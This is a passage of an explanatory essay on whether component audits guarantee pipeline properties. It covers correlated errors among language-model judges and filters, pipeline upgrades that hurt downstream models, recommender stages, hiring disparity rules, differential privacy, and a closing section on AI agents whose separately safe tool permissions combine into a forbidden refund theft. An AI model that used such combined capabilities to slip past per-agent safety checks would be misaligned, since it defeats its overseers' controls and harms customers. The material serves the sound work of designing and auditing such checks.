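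Component errors seem to coincide often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer substantially more often than the one third of the time expected by chance, and the more accurate models agreed the most. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found heavy overlap between agents that ran on the same model, but this study also found it between models from different companies.

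Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges, which are language models that decide which of two answers is better. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two components with the same error rate p and an error correlation ρ,

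P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two filters each missed 5% of forbidden drafts and had this correlation, about 2.9% of forbidden drafts would get past both. The correlation in the indirect-wording example is lower, at 0.47, so that example was not especially pessimistic.

A related formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, built from five smaller models with two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel estimates an average about as precisely as 3.5 independent judges would. This figure can't be used to predict how often the panel's majority is right.

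Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained an even lower figure. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their error correlation of 0.39 made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

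Some of that shortfall may come from the answer key, which was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and if the majority was mistaken on an item, nine correct judges would count as nine simultaneous errors. Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall, but adjusting for difficulty does not remove errors in the key. A separate test on pairs of answers also gave a figure of about two independent judges, so the answer key is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

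Studies of forecasting and legal questions found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecast errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but identifying which one required knowing the answers.

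Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same pairs of answers, a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. Mixing may work better for filters than for votes, because a weak filter can block a draft that every strong filter has missed, though it will probably also block more good drafts.

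### Improvements that make the system worse

The two filters work side by side. When one component instead supplies another's input, it may be impossible to predict the effect of an error from its size. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies cases called self-defeating improvements, in which engineers replace a model with one that does better on its own test, but a later model in the chain does worse, even after it is retrained on the new inputs.

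Let v be the earlier model and w the later one, and let R be the later model's average loss. R* is the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the original data. Given v's output, w† is the best possible later model, w° is the best of the type that the engineers use, and w is the one that they actually trained. Then

R(w) − R* = [R(w†) − R*] + [R(w°) − R(w†)] + [R(w) − R(w°)]

The three brackets are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. An improvement to v can increase any of them:

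- Upstream error rises if v discards information that the later model needs. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which makes it useless for telling breeds apart.
- Approximation error rises if v's output becomes more accurate but harder to use. The later model may be able to draw only a straight boundary between two classes when the new output needs a curved one.
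- Estimation error rises if the later model needs more training examples to use the new output than the engineers have.

A pipeline with two earlier models also has a compatibility error, because the best version of one model depends on the other. Suppose the retailer's own filter misses 5% of forbidden drafts, all of them about gift cards. The vendor's filter misses 8%, none of them about gift cards, so no forbidden draft gets past both. The vendor then releases a version that misses only 5%, but these are the same gift-card drafts that the retailer's filter misses. The vendor's audit result has improved, but the share of forbidden drafts that gets past both filters has risen from 0 to 5%. Retraining a later component that receives only the filters' verdicts would not help, because the two filters now give the same verdict on every forbidden draft.

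Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images from two side-by-side cameras, and a simple program converts disparity into distance. Two more models use the distances to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers compared a disparity model trained to minimize distance errors with one trained to minimize disparity errors, and tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. They scored detection by average precision, where higher is better.

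| Measure | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The disparity error fell, but car detection got worse with both designs, probably because distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 meters away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating it by one pixel puts the object at about 10.3 meters. At 40 meters the disparity is only 10 pixels, and the same mistake puts the object at 44.4 meters. Training on disparity error penalizes both mistakes equally. The improved model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 meters, but the model was worse beyond that, where most of the cars were.

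This explanation does not work for pedestrians, because the researchers scored detection only for those within 20 meters. Point-RCNN had more accurate disparities for these pedestrians, but its score still fell by almost seven points. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detector had trouble learning from distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, Point-RCNN scored 30.53 with the original disparity model and 34.20 with the improved one. The upgrade now helped, but only returned Point-RCNN to about its original score. Frustum PointNet improved to 46.14.

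The losses for cars are only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for them. An auditor could also have predicted them by measuring the disparity error separately at each distance. The loss for pedestrians is stronger evidence for system-safety critics, because the same audit would have shown an improvement where it mattered. To predict that loss, the auditor would have needed to know how the engineers trained the detector.

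### Two stages of recommendation

YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest choose what to show their users in two stages. Fast models called nominators each pick candidates from a large collection, and a slower, more accurate ranker chooses among the candidates. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, measure such a system by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not showing the best item. The regret splits exactly into two parts:

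total regret = (best item − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

The first bracket comes from the nominators and the second from the ranker, so the errors add, as supporters of component guarantees would want.

Some learning algorithms have a proven limit on their regret that holds even if an adversary chooses the options in every round. If the ranker uses one of these algorithms, the same limit holds for the two-stage system, because nominators can't do anything that an adversary couldn't. In terms of contracts, the ranker's guarantee assumes nothing about which candidates it will receive, so there is no assumption for a nominator to break.

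A three-item example shows that the nominators have no such protection. Nominator A can propose only item 1, and nominator B can propose item 2 or item 3. Each item has three features, but B uses only two of them for speed. It estimates an item's reward as a weighted sum of those two features.

| Item | Features that B sees | True reward | B's estimate, trained on all items | B's estimate, trained on its own items |
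| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

If b is the weight on B's second feature, B estimates a reward of b for item 3 and −b for item 1. Training on all the items minimizes (0.25 + b)² + (1 − b)², which gives b = 0.375. B therefore rates item 3 below item 2 and proposes item 2. The ranker correctly prefers item 2 to item 1, so the user gets a reward of 0.50 instead of 1 in every round. More data does not help because b is already the best fit.

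If B trains only on items that it can propose, b becomes 1 and the problem disappears. But Hron and colleagues also give a four-item example in which training this way fails and training on everything works, so the right choice depends on which items each nominator can propose.

An audit would probably detect a problem with B, since its estimates for two of the three items are off by 0.625. The example therefore shows that training each stage as well as possible on its own task may not be enough, but it does not rule out finding the fault with a component audit. The regret identity suggests that a better audit of a nominator would compare the best candidate it passes on with the best item it could have proposed.

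An earlier paper, *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), shows that a ranker can also prevent a nominator from learning. In its example, nominator A proposes an item worth 0.50, and nominator B chooses between items worth 0.25 and 0.75. B gives a bonus to items whose worth is uncertain, and it learns an item's worth only when a user sees it. A well-trained ranker never shows the item worth 0.25, so B never learns its worth and mostly keeps proposing it. In those rounds, users get the item worth 0.50 instead of the one worth 0.75. A less well-trained ranker would sometimes have shown the bad item, and B would have learned to avoid it. The researchers fixed the problem by having the ranker share its estimates with the nominators.

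Two-stage systems can also perform much better than their parts, and in the 2021 study's experiments they clearly outperformed any single nominator. In the Amazon review data, about 10% of the items gave the best reward, so even ten nominators choosing at random from separate pools would include at least one of those items about 65% of the time. Hron and colleagues then improved precision in most settings by training the nominators together, so that each could specialize. In *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained the later stage to correct noise in the earlier stage's scores. They note that most existing work still optimizes each stage separately.

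### Whether an accurate scorer is a good teacher

Developers who train a generator on a scorer's ratings face a similar problem. They usually choose the scorer by its accuracy, meaning how often it rates the better of two answers higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate scorer can train a generator more slowly than a less accurate one. Accuracy depends only on the order of the ratings, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are.

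Suppose a generator writes poor, fair and good drafts equally often. One scorer rates them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks every pair correctly. Another rates them 0.10, 0.90 and 0.80, which ranks one pair in three incorrectly. Training changes how often the generator writes each kind of draft in proportion to how far its rating is from the average. Poor drafts are 0.01 below the average for the accurate scorer and 0.50 below it for the other, so at first the less accurate scorer suppresses them 50 times as fast. With enough training, however, the generator would settle on fair drafts under the less accurate scorer and good drafts under the accurate one.

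An engineer could fix this example by multiplying the accurate scorer's ratings, but would first have to know how widely those ratings vary on this generator's drafts. The same scorer may give widely different ratings to one generator's drafts and nearly equal ratings to another's. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that the best scorer for one language model may not be the best for another. Their experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory.

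*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a new benchmark for scorers predicts results in use. Benchmark scores predicted results well for best-of-n selection, in which the generator stays the same, but less reliably for training. Some scorers that did well on the benchmark produced worse generators when the two came from different base models. The researchers advise developers to apply the method that produced the top scorer to their own model, rather than simply use that scorer.

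These results suggest that a component audit is more useful for a selector than for training, although the limits on selection still apply. For training, the developer also needs to know how much the ratings vary across this generator's drafts and which base models are used. A trial run with the actual pair would show the effects of both.

### What a joint audit can establish

For the two filters, a joint audit takes little more work than separate ones. The auditor runs both filters on the same 1,200 forbidden drafts, rather than on separate samples, and records which drafts each one misses. If 10% of the drafts are indirect, as in the earlier example, the expected result is as follows.

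| | Vendor's filter catches | Vendor's filter misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer's filter catches | 1,110 | 30 |
| Retailer's filter misses | 30 | 30 |

Each filter misses 60 drafts, or 5%, and separate audits would report only that. The table also shows that 30 drafts got past both filters, when we would expect three if their errors were independent. The auditor can now say with 95% confidence that at most about 3.4% of such drafts get past both. With only the separate error rates, the auditor could not have set that limit below 5%.

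Showing a much lower rate of joint failure takes many more tests, which is why it is tempting to assume independence. If two components each failed at most once in 1,000 times, and did so independently, both would fail together at most once in a million times. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about three million tests of the pair without a joint failure.

If each vendor ran its filter on the same public set of drafts and published the result for every draft, anyone could combine the results into the table without testing the filters together. The joint failure rate of two filters that don't affect each other would then follow from two component audits. This would support the view that component guarantees compose, but the test drafts would have to resemble the ones the retailer's generator writes. The retailer would also have to recount the joint misses whenever a vendor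 changed its filter, as the gift-card example shows.

Publishing every result would not be enough for the car's detectors or the recommender, because changing one component changes what the next one receives or learns. For these systems, the auditor has to run the actual combination, retrain the later component if the engineers plan to do so, and measure the final result. This test would have revealed the loss in pedestrian detection before release. Its result would have supported claims about the disparity model only when used with that detector and the detector's training data, not in any other car.

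## Which whole-pipeline properties can be divided among components

Detection accuracy depended on the disparity model, the detector and the training data together, so nobody could have divided the accuracy requirement among them in advance. Requirements for some other properties can be divided. Hiring is a useful example because the arithmetic is simple and American courts have argued about it for decades.

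Suppose a company uses one model to screen résumés and another to rank the applicants who pass, and makes offers to those ranked highest.

| Stage | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio of rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Résumé screen | 1,600 of 4,000 | 1,360 of 4,000 | 0.85 |
| Ranker | 400 of 1,600 | 289 of 1,360 | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 400 of 4,000 | 289 of 4,000 | 0.7225 |

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate. Both models pass this test with a ratio of 0.85, but the whole process fails it.

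Multiplying the two stages' ratios gives the overall ratio, so stages that each meet the 0.80 pass mark can still fall below it together. To guarantee 0.80 overall, two stages with equal ratios each need at least 0.894, and five each need at least 0.956. The company could write these stricter marks into its vendors' contracts. However, the ranker's ratio describes only the applicants this screen lets through, so the company would have to measure it again after changing the screen.

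### What American law checks

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal agencies. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on too few people.

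Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" rule, if the whole process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually will not expect the employer to evaluate each stage, and will not act against a single stage. If it does, the employer should evaluate each stage. For the company above, this might not identify a stage that caused the impact, since each model passes the four-fifths test.

The bottom-line rule has the opposite weakness to component audits, as the Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) illustrates. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 (54%) passed, compared with 206 (80%) of the 259 white candidates. The ratio of these pass rates was 0.68, well below four-fifths. The state then promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates who had passed, or 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white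 candidates. Among those who passed, the promotion rate for Black candidates was about 2.5 times the rate for white candidates, which more than offset the exam's disparity.

Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the state defended itself by citing its overall promotion results, or "bottom line." Most federal courts that had considered this defense had accepted it, according to *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990). The Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four. The law forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race, and promoting other Black candidates did nothing for the four who had failed. The state therefore had to show that the exam measured skills relevant to the job. The Court added that a different clause of the same law might, on its own, have supported looking only at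 the overall result.

An employer can check each stage separately to establish that none disproportionately excludes a group without a job-related reason. To establish that groups have similar overall chances, it has to calculate or measure those chances across the whole process.

The Guidelines may not last long. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, calls them unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. It also objects that they leave the employer to find out which stage caused a disparity, rather than requiring the challenger to prove it. If courts agree, applicants who lose out through two stages with ratios of 0.85 each may have difficulty naming a stage to challenge.

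Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law. But the EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review. On that timetable, the Guidelines still apply in December 2026. Rescinding them would not bind the other agencies or repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

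### When fairness multiplies

The four-fifths rule compares all applicants, whether or not they could do the job. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) instead use equal opportunity, which requires that qualified members of both groups have the same chance of selection. Bower and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing the chances to differ by a factor, and prove that the factors from successive stages multiply.

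Consider only the applicants who would do the job well. Let a₀ be the share of them in the majority group who pass the screen, and a₁ the share in the minority group. Among those who pass, let b₀ and b₁ be the shares who receive offers. Suppose that

a₁ ≥ (1 + ε) × a₀ and b₁ ≥ (1 + δ) × b₀

Nobody receives an offer without passing the screen, so the share of well-suited applicants who receive offers is a₀b₀ in the majority group and a₁b₁ in the minority group. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

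a₁b₁ ≥ (1 + ε)(1 + δ) × a₀b₀

If both factors are 0.85, well-suited minority applicants have at least 0.7225 times the majority's chance of an offer.

The theorem also implies that a correction has the same effect on final hires at either stage. In an example by Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, and the same proportion of each group is qualified. If the company triples the minority's relative chance of an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants on average. If it triples their relative chance at the hiring stage instead, it interviews 18 and 2. Both policies average 1.5 majority hires and 0.5 minority hires. But if the company makes the correction at the interview stage and then cuts the minority's relative chance to a third at the hiring stage, the correction is canceled and the averages become 1.8 and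 0.2.

The proof holds only if the screen's fairness is judged by how it treats people who would do the job well, even if its makers built it to find good résumés. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would do the job well. Of these, 80 in the majority group have good résumés, but only 40 in the minority group do, because fewer had help writing one. The screen passes everyone with a good résumé, and the company then hires half of the remaining well-suited applicants in each group.

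An auditor who tests the screen against its own target finds perfect equality, because good résumés pass in both groups. The hiring stage is also perfectly equal. Yet the company hires 40 of the well-suited majority applicants and 20 of the well-suited minority applicants, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor instead tests the screen against the final target, its ratio is 40/80 = 0.5, and the theorem gives the correct total. The whole disparity comes from the specification gap between a good résumé and a good employee.

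Bower and colleagues consider their condition reasonable when one organization controls both stages, and expect it to fail in many other settings. Even a single organization may find it hard to check. A company learns how well people work only after hiring them, so it has no performance records for applicants the screen rejected. It could let a random sample of rejected applicants through to the next stage. This would take some interviews but would let the auditor estimate the right figure.

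### Two fair stages and an unfair pipeline

The hiring totals could at least be calculated from the right stage figures. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a case in which both stages score perfectly and the pipeline can still be arbitrarily unfair.

They use individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. D(u, v), a number between 0 and 1, measures how different two people u and v are for the task. A procedure for choosing a team is fair if any two people's chances of selection differ by at most D(u, v). A scorer that then rates the team's members is fair within the team if any two members' scores also differ by at most D(u, v).

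Suppose a firm divides 100 employees into ten fixed teams of ten and picks one team at random for a project. It then gives every member of the chosen team a bonus, but only if that team is team 7. The selection stage is perfectly fair because every employee has a 10% chance of being picked. The bonus stage is perfectly fair within each team because teammates always receive the same treatment. But the pipeline as a whole is unfair, because an employee on team 7 has a 10% chance of a bonus and an equally good colleague on team 3 has none. The same is true however the firm divides the teams, so it could deny bonuses to everybody it dislikes by keeping them off team 7.

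An auditor could catch this example by comparing scores across teams as well as within them. This would not work in general, because many reasonable scorers depend on who else is on the team. For example, a firm might promote the best performer on each team. If it always puts Alice with a star and the equally able Bob with beginners, Bob will be promoted and Alice will not. Dwork and colleagues point out that a well-meaning firm can cause this, for instance by giving every employee from a minority group a senior mentor on the team.

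Dwork and colleagues argue that auditing only the finished pipeline would catch unfairness but give the designer of a single stage no guidance. They also object that it ties the company to one complete design, although employers often have to change their pay policies as the market changes. These objections are practical and don't dispute the accuracy of an end-to-end audit.

Their remaining objection is that an audit of the whole pipeline can miss some kinds of unfairness. Suppose Alice and Bob differ by 0.1, each has a 10% chance of being hired, and the firm never hires both. If hired, Alice is always promoted and Bob never is. Their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%, so the pipeline passes because this gap is no larger than the 0.1 difference between them. But it would look very unfair to them once they held job offers, since Alice's would come with a 100% chance of promotion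 and Bob's with none. Averages can also hide differences in certainty. Danielle's offer might always come with a 70% chance of promotion, while 70% of Charlie's possible offers guarantee it and the other 30% rule it out. These are good reasons to choose the end-to-end measure carefully. An auditor who compared the full range of outcomes among people with offers would notice both problems.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to design the team-selection stage for a family of later scorers. The company declares in advance which scorers it might use, and the selection stage is robust if the pipeline treats similar people similarly with every scorer in the family. The company can then switch between these scorers without redesigning the selection stage.

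For example, the firm might declare that promotions will depend only on how an employee's ability ranks within the team. It could then choose teams so that, for every team containing Alice but not Bob, the same team with Bob in Alice's place is equally likely. Since Alice and Bob are equally able, they have the same chance of each rank, and therefore the same chance of promotion under any scorer in the family. The family excludes the bonus for team 7 because it depends on the team's number. It also excludes a manager who switches to equal bonuses after seeing that an unpopular colleague would win the largest one, because the scorer must not be chosen in response to the team.

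This is effectively a contract, with the declared family as the selection stage's assumption. Components can again be replaced separately, but only because the designer of the early stage knew something about the later one. Dwork and colleagues find that fairness in such pipelines requires some dependence of this kind.

### Losses that add

Some sequences of decisions cause less severe problems. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Dwork and Ilvento that when several procedures independently classify people for the same task, unfairness grows only gradually with each one. They compare this growth to how privacy losses accumulate under differential privacy, one of the clearest cases of a property that composes.

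Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about one person. Suppose the retailer publishes refund statistics with random noise added to each figure. The release is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one customer's record changes the probability of any possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, that limit is about 1.11, so the output reveals little about whether a particular customer's record was included.

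If the retailer makes two releases with independent noise, the probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities. One record can therefore change it by a factor of at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The losses add, so ten releases at 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1.0, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. This holds even if an analyst chooses the later statistics after seeing the earlier ones. The retailer can therefore set a total budget and divide it among teams that never talk to each other, as long as someone tracks the total loss.

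Differential privacy composes well because each guarantee covers every possible set of records and every possible output. The refund scorer's limit on every draft still held after selection for the same reason. But the addition rule assumes that each release uses independent random noise, which an audit of a single release cannot check. Suppose one team publishes the total value of refunds and another publishes the total for everyone except one customer. If a programming mistake gives both teams the same noise, each release would still pass its own privacy audit, but anyone could subtract one figure from the other and learn that customer's refunds exactly.

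### A property that had to be strengthened

Noninterference is a computer-security property which requires that nothing secret users do can affect what public users see. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough studied versions of this property for systems that behave partly at random, and found that two components that were each secure could leak secrets when connected. Security researchers replaced noninterference with a stronger property that holds for the connected system if it holds for each component.

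In a small example, components A and B each count the secret messages they send and receive. At some point each stops counting and publicly announces whether its count is odd or even. Both also send secret messages at random, so either announcement is possible whatever messages come in. An observer who sees only one component's announcement can't draw any firm conclusion about its secret inputs.

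Now an engineer connects them, so that A's secret messages go to B and B's go to A, and A signals B when to stop counting. Every message between them adds one to both counts, so the counts can differ only because of secret messages from outside. If A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even", the observer knows that at least one such message arrived.

McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, requires that a secret message leave the possible public behavior unchanged from the moment it arrives, even if a public input follows immediately. B does not satisfy this because, if the stop signal comes right after a secret message, B has no time to send another message of its own, so the secret message changes its announcement. McCullough proved that connecting restrictive components always gives a restrictive system.

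However, restrictiveness rules out some components that would be harmless in many systems, perhaps including B on its own. The same tradeoff applies to the refund service. A small average error across drafts does not guarantee a small error on the selected draft. A small error on every draft would, but very few learned scorers can meet that standard. Some property that composes can usually be found, but it is hard to find one that is strong enough to imply what people want and weak enough for real components to satisfy.

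### Two agents that become dangerous together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the question to AI agents and the tools they can use. Suppose one of the retailer's agents can change the account that receives a customer's refunds, and another can approve refunds. Neither agent alone can send a refund to a thief's account, but together they can.

Spera represents this with a set of capabilities and rules for combining them. Under each rule, anyone who has all the capabilities on one list also gains those on another. An analyst finds what a group of agents can do by starting with the capabilities they hold and applying every rule whose conditions are met until no new capabilities appear. The resulting set is called the closure. A group is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

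An example with three capabilities proves the theorem that two safe groups can combine into an unsafe one. Let u₁ be changing the account, u₂ approving refunds, and f paying a thief, which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The closures of {u₁} and {u₂} are the sets themselves, so an agent with either capability alone is safe. The closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents combined are unsafe.

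The failure can occur only if some rule requires more than one earlier capability. If every capability follows from a single earlier one, any capability the agents can reach together is one that at least one of them could already reach alone, so checking each agent separately is enough.

Spera therefore measured how often ordinary tasks involve joint conditions, using records of language models working with several tools. Of the records from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together. A typical example is finding the cheapest trip, which requires both a flight search and a hotel search. The figure does not measure how often agents reached anything forbidden or how often separate safety checks failed.

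TaskBench supplies its own dependency labels. A program had to infer the dependencies in ToolBench, although two people who labeled a sample of 50 records by hand agreed with each other fairly well.

Spera has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper lists Spera's affiliation as the company Minerva CQ and states that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. This is a reason to be more careful about the conclusion that developers need a new kind of audit, but not to doubt the theorem, which a reader can check in a minute. Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is not new, since security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions to gain dangerous ones.

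One of Spera's other theorems is wrong. It states that each added capability enlarges the closure by less as the collection grows, and Spera uses it to guarantee the quality of a quick search method. In the three-capability example, however, adding u₂ to an empty collection enlarges the closure by one, while adding it to {u₁} enlarges it by two. The theorem about safety does not depend on this mistake.

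### What the agents' auditors could report instead

Spera concludes that component-level safety checks are structurally insufficient, however carefully engineers design the components. This is true if each auditor reports only "safe" or "unsafe". But if each auditor reports a complete list of an agent's capabilities, anyone with the rules can merge the lists and compute what the agents can do together, without running them. As with the hiring ratios, the whole can be assessed by combining the information behind the verdicts, but not from the verdicts alone.

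The calculation is fast. For each rule, a program counts the conditions not yet met. Whenever the group gains a capability, the program lowers the count of every rule that needs it, and applies a rule when its count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k conditions, the work grows in proportion to n + m × k. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four conditions would need on the order of 21,000 steps. The retailer also does not have to repeat the calculation for every combination of agents. In this model, removing a capability can never make a safe group unsafe, so if all the agents together are safe, every smaller group is too.

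Finding all the smallest dangerous combinations can take much longer because there may be so many. If a theft needs one capability from each of 20 interchangeable pairs, there are over a million such combinations. Spera also states that checking whether a given combination is one of the smallest is hard in general, but this is another mistake. A program can calculate the closure of the combination, then recalculate it with each capability removed in turn. The combination is one of the smallest if it is dangerous as a whole and safe after every removal. A retailer that only wants to know whether its current agents are safe together does not need the full list.

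A stronger requirement on each component would also work, as restrictiveness does. The retailer could publish a list of permitted capabilities whose closure contains nothing forbidden, and require every agent to stay within it. Any number of compliant agents would then be safe together, because their combined capabilities would still be on the list. The list could include changing accounts or approving refunds, but not both. The retailer would have to leave the other job to its clerks, even though an agent that did only that job would pass Spera's test on its own.

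All of these checks depend on the rules being complete. If nobody has written down that changing an account and approving a refund together allow theft, the closure will not include theft, and the program will report that the agents are safe. The earlier disagreement over who supplies the list of assumptions therefore applies here too.

### Why scores and filters are harder

Capabilities suit this treatment because an agent either has permission to use a tool or does not, and a retailer may want to rule out theft altogether. A scorer's errors differ because what matters is how often they happen. Almost any language model can occasionally write a forbidden draft, almost any learned filter will miss some, and almost any scorer will sometimes rank a bad draft first. If an analyst wrote a rule that these three capabilities together let a bad answer reach a customer, the closure would include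 bad answers for nearly every pipeline, whether they made up one answer in ten or one in a million.

Spera suggests an extension in which rules apply only with some probability. To use it for the refund service, the retailer would need to know how often the filter and the scorer fail on the same drafts, and how strongly the selector favors those drafts. The components' separate error rates do not provide either figure.

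Filters also fit Spera's framework badly because adding a component can only add capabilities, so it can never make an unsafe system safe, which is the purpose of a filter. An analyst can represent a perfect filter by deleting the rules it blocks, but this assumes that the filter blocks them, and the closure check cannot test that assumption.

Spera's theorem therefore proves that separate approvals can fail for permissions, but it does not show how large the system-level Goodhart error is. That error cannot be calculated from component results as simply as hiring ratios and privacy losses can, because it can grow with the number of drafts the selector chooses among while the scorer's audit result stays the same. The retailer can still divide a limit on this error among its components, but the scorer's share must limit its error on the drafts the selector will choose, or on every draft.
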